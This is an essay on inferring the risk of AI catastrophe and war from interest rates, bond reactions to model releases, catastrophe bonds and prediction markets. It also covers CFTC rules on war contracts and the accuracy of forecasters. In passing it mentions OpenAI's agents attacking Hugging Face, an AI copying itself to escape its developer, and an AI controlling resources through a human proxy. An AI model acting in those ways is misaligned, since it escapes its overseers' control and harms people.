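In January 2023, real rates on bonds lasting 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong, in which case people who expected it could borrow cheaply. Rates have since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He still thought it was far lower than it would be if investors expected explosive growth or extinction soon. He also said that one could not reliably tell from interest rates whether investors expected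 growth to rise to 5%.

The same limit applies to extinction. These are the approximate effects of four beliefs on the real interest rate, if all investors held them and nothing else changed:

| Belief | Implied yearly hazard | Addition to the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters, 2022) | 0.005% | 0.005 |
| 3% by 2100 (AI specialists, 2022) | 0.04% | 0.04 |
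| 10% within ten years | 1.05% | 1.05 |
| 50% within 3.7 years (roughly Colbourn, 2024) | 17% | About 17 or more |

Interest rates clearly show that investors as a group don't share Colbourn's view. But rates can't settle the disagreement between the superforecasters and the specialists, because the difference between their forecasts would change rates by less than 0.04 percentage points, and bond yields often move by more than that in a day. Even a 10% risk within a decade could go unnoticed in a rate of 2.75%, because economists' usual values for σ run from 0.2 to 2, so 1% growth alone could contribute anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percentage points.

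### Objections to reading the rate this way

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-protected bonds and economists' forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. This supports the growth part of the equation, but the data come from ordinary economies and include nothing like 30% growth. No comparable record exists for extinction, so Chow and colleagues rely on research into how the risk of death affects saving.

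Uncertainty can hide the effect of extinction risk. People who don't know whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate. In Chow and colleagues' equation, this subtracts

variance of growth / (2σ²).

If σ is 1 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points, the variance is 0.04 and the rate falls by two points, which cancels the effect of a 2% yearly hazard. Growth might also fail to raise the rate if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if new products keep making extra money worth having, but extinction risk would still raise it in either case.

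Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". AI could enrich company owners while workers lose income, and worried workers might put more money into safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the safe rate falls to nearly zero. In an earlier model of his, households compete to build up wealth before AI arrives, and one-year rates reach 10% to 16%. Since one economist's models can differ that much, a low rate is weak evidence about what investors expect from AI.

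Market prices may also be slow to reflect a fear of extinction. A trader who expects extinction can bet that bond prices will fall, but profits only if other investors come to share that fear while there is still time to spend the money.

### How bonds reacted to new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in bond yields instead of their level. The latest version (July 2026) covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

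To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 random sets of dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the actual releases. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, a change this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the fifteen trading days on either side of a release. For thirty days on either side, it would occur 13% of the time, which is not statistically significant. They then split the releases by whether Metaculus users moved their median date for general AI earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, and was significant in both windows. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13.

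The simple Ramsey rule predicts that interest rates will rise, not fall, if faster AI progress means either more growth or more danger. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's basic model implies that each release cut expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme event (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points. Over thirty releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points. Investors would have had to start by putting the yearly chance at 2.93% or more, which is at least 26% over a decade, and then steadily lower their estimate as AI improved. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi turn to other explanations.

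They also test whether extinction fears could fully explain the fall in yields by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected bonds that have the same end date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its expected probability should move both prices by the same percentage and leave their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change for bonds lasting nine years or more, although the evidence for some of them was marginal. Changes in the expected chance of extinction therefore can't be the whole explanation.

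Maresca's account, in which AI makes bond buyers poorer, would explain the fall, as would one in which AI makes wealthy people richer and they save most of the gain. Growth from AI may also make it easier for the US government to repay its debts, but the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

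The result could also be fragile. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the periods overlap, and dropping certain pairs or trios of dates removes the statistical significance. A separate analysis by Daniel Björkegren found that yields rose when companies released models that anyone could download and fell when they kept the models to themselves. Investors probably respond to news about AI, but their response cannot yet be turned into a probability of catastrophe.

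Company spending is evidence that some investors expect AI to be very profitable, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction, because companies gain nothing by preparing for a future in which they have no customers. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the spending implies high expected growth with great uncertainty in the paper's model.

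### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers have sold catastrophe bonds since the 1990s, mainly to cover natural disasters. Investors put up their money at the start and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money they put up, and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Since the money is already set aside, the insurer doesn't have to collect from investors who may have been ruined by the same disaster.

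The break-even formula works here too. If a one-year bond pays 10% when a safe one pays 4%, and investors lose their whole investment in a disaster, they break even when the probability of disaster is 1 - 1.04/1.10, or about 5.5%. Their actual estimate is probably lower, because investors also want to be paid for taking a risk.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes such bonds for the most advanced AI systems, partly to push developers towards stricter safety standards. Daniel Reti, who co-wrote it, runs a start-up that measures AI risk and could benefit if the bonds were adopted. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a version for the unpredictable behaviour of present-day systems. A developer whose system looked more dangerous would have to pay investors more, which would give it a reason to make the system safer. Both kinds of bond exist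 only as designs.

The hardest part would be writing the trigger, the condition under which investors lose their money. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers asked what it would mean for an AI to control resources if a fund held them in the name of a person who did whatever the AI wanted. Investors would also have no history of losses to set a price from, whereas with hurricanes they can at least start from a century of storms.

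No bond can insure against extinction, so *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that governments charge AI developers a compulsory fee based on how much risk they create. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk, and the government would score their answers with the Bayesian truth serum to encourage honesty. The fee would give developers a reason to be careful before any catastrophe, but it would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates.

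## Prediction markets on war, AI disaster and extinction

Each of Caplan's bets required two people to find each other and agree on terms. On a prediction market, strangers can trade on the same question at any time, and anyone can read the price without betting. That price can be a useful forecast of a military strike next week, but it is almost worthless as a forecast of extinction.

### How orders become a price

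An exchange collects offers to buy and sell. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a certain war starts by December. The highest offer to buy "yes" is 6 cents, and the lowest offer to sell it is 9 cents. No trade happens until someone accepts one of those prices or makes a better offer. If worrying news arrives, some traders will pay the 9 cents. Once they have bought everything offered at that price, the next seller may want 12.

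Offers for "no" belong to the same list, because buying "no" at 93 cents is the same bet as selling "yes" at 7 cents. One "yes" and one "no" together always pay a dollar, so if one trader bids 7 cents for "yes" and another bids 93 cents for "no", the exchange takes their combined dollar and gives each trader the contract they bid for.

The published figure, which readers treat as the market's probability, is usually the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers.

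Traders rarely agree, so the price has to be some mixture of their beliefs. The mixture is simple if they all stake their money in the way that makes it grow fastest in the long run. A trader with wealth w who believes the probability is p then buys

w(p - q) / (q(1 - q))

contracts at price q, or sells if the result is negative. Every contract that someone buys, someone else must sell, so these amounts add up to zero. Since q(1 - q) is the same for everyone, the price has to be the average of all the beliefs, weighted by wealth. If 100 traders with $1,000 each put the risk at 1%, and one trader with $100,000 puts it at 10%, the price is 5.5 cents.

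### Why the price fails for extinction

That result assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the winner whether or not the event happens. A catastrophe changes this. Let m be the value of a dollar after the event, compared with a dollar if the event doesn't happen. Someone who buys "yes" at price q gains 1 - q dollars with probability p, each worth m, and otherwise loses q dollars. They break even when pm(1 - q) = (1 - p)q, which gives

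q = pm / (pm + 1 - p).

The price of a "yes" contract that pays $1 if an event happens depends on both the event's probability and how much a dollar would be worth to traders afterwards. If an event with a 5% chance would cost traders their jobs and make each dollar twice as valuable to them, the price is 9.5 cents, because "yes" works like insurance. If it would leave banks and shops half working, so that a dollar is worth half as much, the price is 2.6 cents. If it would kill everyone, a dollar would be worth nothing to them, so the price is zero, even if the chance of extinction is 50% or 90%.

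Prices on extinction are nevertheless above zero on Manifold, where the stakes are play money. Some traders treat the question as an opinion poll, and others hope to sell at a higher price later. A sceptic who bets against them can't lose, but the bet isn't necessarily a good investment.

### Money tied up for decades

Suppose everyone agrees that an event has a 1% chance of happening within ten years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in ten years is worth 67.6 cents today, so "yes" is worth 0.7 cents and "no" is worth 66.9. Nobody wants to buy either for more than it is worth. Because the two prices add up to a dollar, "no" costs less than 66.9 cents only when "yes" costs more than 33.1. No trader can gain by trading while "yes" is priced between 0.7 and 33.1 cents. The contract could therefore stay at 30 cents for years, and a newspaper could report a 30% risk even though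 every trader put it at 1%.

The range widens with the deadline:

| Time to deadline | Lowest stable price of "yes" | Highest stable price of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0 cents | 4.8 cents |
| 5 years | 0.8 cents | 18.6 cents |
| 10 years | 0.7 cents | 33.1 cents |
| 30 years | 0.3 cents | 69.5 cents |

These figures assume that all the traders give the event a 1% chance and that the exchange pays no interest.

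### Fees, long shots and disputed results

Fees and minimum prices that hardly matter in an election market can also distort the prices of unlikely events. If an exchange charges one cent a contract, a trader who puts a risk at 1% gains nothing by correcting a price of 2 cents. An exchange whose lowest price is one cent can't display the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

Gamblers have long been known to overpay for long shots, both at racecourses and on exchanges. In 2025 the economists Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi and found that people who bought at under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average. An average loss of 60% on 5-cent contracts means the events happened about 2% of the time.

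Few people trade on most of these questions. The head of a company that sells AI forecasts analysed Kalshi and Polymarket for the magazine Asterisk (2026). He counted 2,821 markets on risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures, which had attracted $3.8 billion in total. Most of the money went to a small number of popular questions, so the average was about $1.3 million per market but the median was $82,000. Markets with more trading were more accurate only among those that lasted at least 90 days. In one lightly traded market on German COVID-19 cases in late 2021, the price was 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived, but the answer was "yes".

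Traders also can't be sure that the exchange will pay. Kalshi ran a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose power. American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports that Kalshi didn't pay "yes" holders their dollar, because the contract contained a "death carveout", and settled their positions at the last traded price. Kalshi later said it would offer refunds.

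Such a clause distorts the price from the first day. Suppose a leader has a 10% chance of leaving office alive and a 20% chance of being killed there. A "yes" contract pays a dollar in the first case and returns roughly its own price, q, in the second. So q = 0.10 + 0.20q, which gives a price of 12.5 cents. A reader who didn't know about the clause would think the leader had a 12.5% chance of losing power, when the true chance was 30%.

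### Which repairs work

Paying interest on stakes reduces what traders lose by tying up their money. If the exchange pays 3.5% a year when the market rate is 4%, the highest stable price for the ten-year contract in the example falls from 33.1 cents to 5.7. Kalshi introduced interest on open positions in 2024. This is the simplest of the fixes and works well for events that the exchange would survive. It doesn't help with extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the interest.

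Contracts on the same event with different deadlines show when traders expect the danger. If "yes" costs 8 cents for June and 22 cents for December, the implied risk between June and December, given that the event hasn't happened by the June deadline, is (0.22 - 0.08) / (1 - 0.08), or 15%. The earlier contracts also return traders' money sooner. But a series is less useful if its most distant contracts are poorly priced. In early 2025, separate Manifold markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 all stood at 12% or 13%, probably because hardly anyone cared to trade on the difference. Taken literally, these prices would mean that a world which survives until 2060 is almost perfectly safe for the next ninety years.

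Bettors who win contracts on smaller disasters can survive to collect, but these contracts measure a different risk. Estimating the chance of extinction from them still requires judging how often a disaster that kills a thousand people would grow into one that kills eight billion, and similar extrapolations about war have gone badly wrong. Markets are more useful for forecasting warning events, such as an AI system copying itself to escape its developer, when forecasters have agreed beforehand how much each event should change their estimates of extinction risk.

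Another repair is to cancel the market before the deadline. Yudkowsky created a Manifold question on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, to be cancelled if people are still here in 2027. Traders then get their stakes back, but until that date any profit or loss counts towards their displayed wealth. In early 2025 his market stood at 13%, while an ordinary market on the same event stood at 5%. The lower price fits the theory that "yes" is a bad buy when nobody can collect. Yudkowsky's followers may also be more likely to find and trade on his question, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the design alone. His market also doesn't measure risk directly, because traders are betting on how the price will move, which depends on what later traders think. Questions settled by a later poll have a similar weakness.

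Using play money or points removes the financial reward for causing harm and avoids most of the legal problems. Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so they can forecast events in 2100 without tying up funds for decades. But they can still never be scored on extinction, and they have little reason beyond pride to correct a figure that looks wrong.

### AI disasters on Manifold and Metaculus

| Event | Platform | Deadline | Figure | Date of figure |
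|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Metaculus | 2032 | 80% | October 2025 |
| AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Metaculus | 2032 | 40% | October 2025 |
| AI causes a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, including through misuse | Manifold | 2030 | 32% | Early 2025 |
| AI disaster causes a million deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Manifold | 2070 | 44% | Early 2025 |
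| AI wipes out humanity (ordinary market) | Manifold | 2030 | 5% | Early 2025 |
| AI wipes out humanity (Yudkowsky's market) | Manifold | 2030 | 13% | Early 2025 |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | Metaculus | 2100 | 2% | Early 2025 |

All these figures predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so they are best read as a record of opinion in 2025.

The 32% is high compared with expert forecasts. In 2026 forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel implied a chance of about 16% by 2031 for an incident with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Almost anything that met Manifold's threshold would also meet the panel's, so the traders' probability should be no higher, but it is twice as high. Loose wording may explain part of the gap. In January 2025 technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value after a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek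 became popular, and the rules of the two Manifold questions with million-death thresholds did not explicitly exclude losses of that kind. Another reason may be that Manifold attracts people interested in AI risk.

Thin trading left visible errors. One Manifold series asked how many people an AI disaster would kill before 2029, counting only cases where the AI acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. The price was 55% for at least 1,000 deaths and 56% for at least 10,000, but the second probability can't be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. A trader could have bought "yes" on 1,000 for 55 cents and "no" on 10,000 for 44. Together these bets would cost 99 cents and pay two dollars if the toll fell between the thresholds, or one dollar otherwise. A trader who didn't expect a toll in that range would therefore have expected to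 earn only one cent in nearly four years. Each market had fewer than 15 traders, and none of them had corrected the error.

Metaculus forecasts can contradict each other too. Its users gave a 7% chance that humanity would be extinct within five years of the first general AI system, but only a 2% chance that AI would cut the population below 5,000. If AI accounts for nearly all of the 7%, both forecasts can be right only if the chance of general AI this century is below about 29%. At the time, Metaculus users gave general AI about a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. Such contradictions can persist because different people answer different questions and no one can make money from the mismatch.

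### Polymarket's nuclear market

On 3 March 2026, three days after the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Polymarket posted on X that its traders saw a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation that year. The market, "Nuclear weapon detonation by...?", offered deadlines of 31 March, 30 June and the end of 2026. Critics objected that people with secret military knowledge could profit from such bets. Polymarket deleted the post and removed the market.

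The Block found a saved copy of the market's page showing at least $650,000 in trades. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that the market was up for only a few hours and drew close to a million dollars. Polymarket stopped the trading and removed the record of the market, although many old and settled bets remain on the site. It had run earlier versions of the question, and all of them ended in "no".

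Polymarket's 22% is far above the expert forecasts. In the 2024 nuclear survey, the specialists' median forecasts for deliberate and inadvertent detonations before 2030 added up to 2.3%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.34% over ten months, less than a sixtieth of Polymarket's figure.

War with Iran was a good reason to raise the forecast. If the war multiplied the risk by five, the forecast would rise from 0.34% to 1.7%. The price of "yes" could then stay as high as 5 cents, because traders who could earn a 4% return elsewhere would buy "no" only if it cost less than about 95 cents. That leaves most of the 22-cent price unexplained. A trader who thought the risk was 1.7% could have bought "no" at 78 cents and expected a 26% return in ten months.

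The gap may exist because traders were also thinking of nuclear tests. The survey excluded test explosions, but the market's title did not, and in October 2025 President Trump had said that the United States would resume nuclear testing. If the market's detailed rules counted tests, a 15% chance of one would account for most of the gap. The market may also have been too new for sceptics to have found it. If the best offer to buy was 4 cents and the best offer to sell was 40, the midpoint would be 22 even if nobody had traded at that price. The expert figures are a better guide to the risk of nuclear war, and a newspaper that quoted the 22% as the chance of an attack would have misled its readers.

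### The argument over betting on war

In 2003 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, where people would trade small sums on the political, economic and military future of eight Middle Eastern countries. The economist Robin Hanson helped design it. Sample screens on the project's website mentioned the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the plan as government-sponsored betting on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, and John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, soon resigned.

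No one ever traded on the Policy Analysis Market, so it is evidence about the politics of such markets but not about how well they forecast. Hanson later rated hundreds of press articles about the project and found that the better-informed ones were more favorable to it, though he was not a neutral judge because he had helped design it. The markets of 2026 have far larger stakes, and traders on Polymarket can use anonymous accounts.

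The most serious objection to these markets is that people can use secret information to bet on them. Shortly before the strikes on Iran, several newly created accounts bet that the United States would attack and made about $1 million together, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps. Another Polymarket trader had made nearly $1 million since 2024 from dozens of bets on American and Israeli military action and won 93% of the five-figure ones, according to *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran* (Rogelberg, 2026). A win rate means little without the prices, because anyone who buys contracts at 93 cents should expect to win 93% of the time and make nothing. But if the bets had been at even odds, the chance of winning at least 28 out of 30 by luck would be about 1 in 2.3 million. In April 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates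 derivatives in the United States, charged an American service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade on the fate of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) points out that most people who know where an attack will take place are forbidden to trade, so the price reflects outsiders' guesses unless someone breaks the law. An illegal trade by an insider would make the price more informative, but the enemy could read it too. The document also describes how people planning an attack could exploit others' trust in the price by buying "no" to push it down and draw attention away from the target. In a market with $82,000 of trades, that would cost very little compared with the attack.

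Bets could also give people a reason to cause the event they bet on. If a contract that pays $1 costs one cent, $1,000 buys a claim to $100,000, so the least likely events offer the largest reward for each dollar staked. This danger is small for nuclear war, since nobody who controls a warhead needs the money and a market with little trading limits how much anyone can win. It is much more realistic for an assassination or a single act of sabotage, which one person can carry out.

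Many people also find such bets offensive. On 3 April 2026 Iranian forces shot down two American military aircraft, and while one crew member was still missing, Polymarket users could bet on the day of the rescue. Seth Moulton, a congressman and former Marine, called it a "dystopian death market". Polymarket took the market down and apologised, and Rogelberg reports that Moulton then pointed to more than 200 other markets on the war. The market was also dangerous, because if someone involved in the search had traded, the Iranians could have inferred from a sudden rise in the price that rescuers had located the missing man.

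Supporters reply that people near a war need forecasts more than anyone. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, says people in the Middle East have told him that they check its prices when deciding whether to sleep near a bomb shelter. In June 2025, when Trump said he was considering a strike on Iran's nuclear programme, many Middle East experts dismissed the idea, but prediction markets gave a 58% chance of strikes that week, and the bombers were soon on their way. Asterisk counts 199 conflict markets that settle within a day or a week, which together track an escalation almost as it happens, and names energy traders and shipping companies as the clearest beneficiaries. Coplan has an obvious interest in this argument, and one correct forecast at 58% is weak evidence that the markets are reliable, though people deciding where to sleep still have to rely on something.

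The same analysis weakens the early-warning argument. It finds that markets help people monitor a danger already in the news, but finds no sign that they detect one that isn't, because a story has to be large before enough people will trade on it. A market on an obscure laboratory or an unknown AI system would probably have had no traders. The analysis also notes that the large exchanges have not shown that they are more accurate than Metaculus, where its author once worked and where nobody can win money from a death. Until they do, most of the public benefit seems available without rewarding people for leaking secrets. The one clear advantage of real money in wartime is that it attracts people with inside knowledge, but the risk that they will leak it is also the strongest reason to forbid such betting.

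### The law on war contracts

In the United States, a 2010 law allows the CFTC to ban contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. A 2011 CFTC rule went further and prohibited registered exchanges from listing any such contracts. Lawyers have disputed since then whether the law permits a blanket ban. In February 2026 the agency withdrew an earlier proposal that would have confirmed the ban, and in June it proposed to judge contracts case by case.

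The June proposal defined war broadly. A single missile strike is enough, whether or not anyone has declared war. The CFTC gave examples of contracts that would and wouldn't fall into the restricted categories:

| Contract | Restricted? |
|---|---|
| Russia strikes Kyiv with a missile or drone in a given quarter | Yes, as war |
| A politically motivated cyberattack cuts electricity transmission in New York for more than a day | Yes, as terrorism |
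| Maduro is out of office by a given date, whatever the cause | Yes, because his assassination would count |
| Maduro loses an election | No |
| A given amount of oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz | No |

The third example matters for forecasts of catastrophe because, under the proposal, a contract counts as involving war, terrorism or assassination if its terms could be met through one of them. By that reasoning, a contract on whether AI will kill 1,000 people would count as a war contract unless its terms excluded deaths from autonomous weapons in battle. A contract on whether an AI model passes a test would not be affected.

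The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. The agency expects to reject the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination, though the rule doesn't ban them automatically, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). A review must begin within 10 days of listing. The exchange receives the agency's written concerns by day 15 and can propose changes by day 30. Staff may send the commissioners a recommendation by day 60, and the exchange may respond by day 70. The contract can stay listed unless the commissioners ban it by day 90.

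That timetable suits long-term contracts better than short-term ones. A market on whether a strike will happen by Friday could open and pay out before the agency had written down its concerns. An exchange might agree to stop trading during the review, but the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that one exchange refused such a request over sports contracts in 2025. The clearer deterrent is that exchanges now know which contracts will probably fail the review.

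The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Senator Adam Schiff has promised to try to overturn it, though his measure would have to survive a presidential veto, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*. Most of the legal fight is about sports contracts, which states want to regulate as gambling. Kalshi's chief lawyer called the rule a "game-changer" for the sports cases, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026).

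A separate rule may do more to curb insider trading. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and that new reporting requirements take effect on 29 January 2027. Investigators could use the identity data to check whether people who made well-timed trades had access to military plans.

Both rules apply to exchanges registered in the United States. The contracts in the Maduro case traded on an unregistered platform, and the CFTC counts the risk of driving trade abroad as a reason not to ban a contract. Other countries mostly rely on gambling law, which does not distinguish between a bet on a war and a bet on a football match. Since 2024, regulators in France, Switzerland, Belgium, Poland, Romania and Singapore have restricted or blocked access to Polymarket because it has no gambling licence.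 Users can often get round these blocks with software that hides their location.

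## Checking the forecasters' record

People usually trust a forecaster on a new question because of a good record on past ones. Nobody has a record on global catastrophes, but participants in the 2022 tournament also answered short-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of these had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared them with the forecasts.

### Who was accurate

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. If individual scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. A sample of the educated public scored far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

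However, individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one forecasting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A "no change" rule gives nuclear war a 0% chance every year, so it scores perfectly until a war happens, when it is completely wrong. Failing to beat it is therefore little evidence about anyone's judgment of catastrophes, but it does count against the idea that these forecasters could predict the next few years unusually well.

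Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 84th. This is a good reason to prefer a panel's median to one person's p(doom), at least for short-term questions. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, but no evidence that it was more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

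### AI and climate technology

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
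| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes have a common cause, since language models improved faster than either group expected. It is therefore safer to treat them as one surprise, which favours the experts over the superforecasters by about 2.5 to 1. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should then be about 71% confident in the experts. Multiplying each column, which assumes the outcomes are independent, would raise the ratio to 65 to 1 and the reader's confidence to 98%.

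The superforecasters were too cautious about AI, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI and less accurate on climate technology. This record supports adjusting the two groups' estimates upwards only for AI capabilities.

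### Accuracy and views on long-term risk

The institute found that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction because of their better judgment, the most accurate participants should also have given lower estimates than the least accurate. The tournament's record therefore gives no reason to prefer either 0.38% or 3% as the estimate for extinction caused by AI.

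A real link could still exist, because 38 questions are a noisy test of skill. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from skill rather than luck. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only 0.15. In a sample of 110 people, about the number who would have finished the tournament at the drop-out rates one commenter quoted, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant. Many of the questions were also related to one another, so the test was weaker than the number 38 suggests.

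The superforecasters' error about AI progress also does not show that they underestimated the danger. A forecaster can misjudge when AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that people would stop a dangerous system. Superforecasters who assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070 gave a median probability of 1% for extinction by 2100, which was lower than the 2% that specialists gave without that assumption. Someone could therefore fully accept that the superforecasters were wrong about AI capabilities and still doubt that extinction is likely.

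The error should still have some effect. The LEAP panel put the risk at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. On those figures, someone who raises the weight on rapid progress from 25% to 45% should raise their overall forecast from 4% to 5.6%. Expecting faster progress can't take their forecast above 10% unless they also come to think advanced AI is more dangerous.

The next group of tournament questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, so the outcome both groups expected would do little to settle their disagreement.

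### Forecasts over 25 years

Long-range forecasts from earlier decades are hard to grade. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague to judge later. The foundation also commissioned a study of these forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from.

Tetlock and colleagues had better material, including more than the nuclear war forecasts of 1997. In 1988 and 1997 they asked a total of 47 people which countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. These are the results for the 25-year forecasts:

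| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for countries that declared nuclear weapons | 72% | 52% |
| Average forecast for countries that didn't | 9% | 13% |
| Brier score, nuclear weapons (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Average forecast for border changes that happened | 37% | 41% |
| Average forecast for border changes that didn't | 14% | 14% |
| Brier score, borders | 0.15 | 0.15 |

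A forecaster who always gave the actual frequency of such events, which nobody could have known beforehand, would have scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. Both groups beat those scores, so some forecasts contain useful information even 25 years ahead.

Another paper on the same data, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well people separated events that happened from those that didn't. Given a random pair of countries, one that declared nuclear weapons within 25 years and one that did not, specialists had a 97% chance of having assigned the higher probability to the one that did, compared with 89% for the other forecasters. The specialists' lead on this measure grew with the length of the forecast.

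These results are encouraging, but Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects and describe their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and specialists already knew about their weapons programmes. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists may have done better on weapons than on borders because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics of border changes. No one has a comparably settled theory of when an AI system would escape control, so the 97% may overstate an AI specialist's advantage.

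The study also found that people who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years usually raised the figure too little for longer periods. If the risk stays constant, a 10% chance over five years becomes 1 - 0.9^5, or 41%, over 25 years. A forecaster whose figure barely rises between 2030 and 2100 should either have a reason to expect the danger to pass or raise the later figure.

### Probabilities below 1%

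No one appears to have published a test of whether forecasters are well calibrated at probabilities below 1% on events like these. Tetlock and colleagues' data can't provide one, because 65% of the answers on their coarse scale were zero. In its 2025 review, the Forecasting Research Institute listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its future projects.

The closest evidence comes from forecasts of ordinary events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated rare events and avoided probabilities close to 0% or 100%. People who overpay for long shots on Kalshi also seem to overestimate rare events. If forecasters of extinction do the same, even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is too high.

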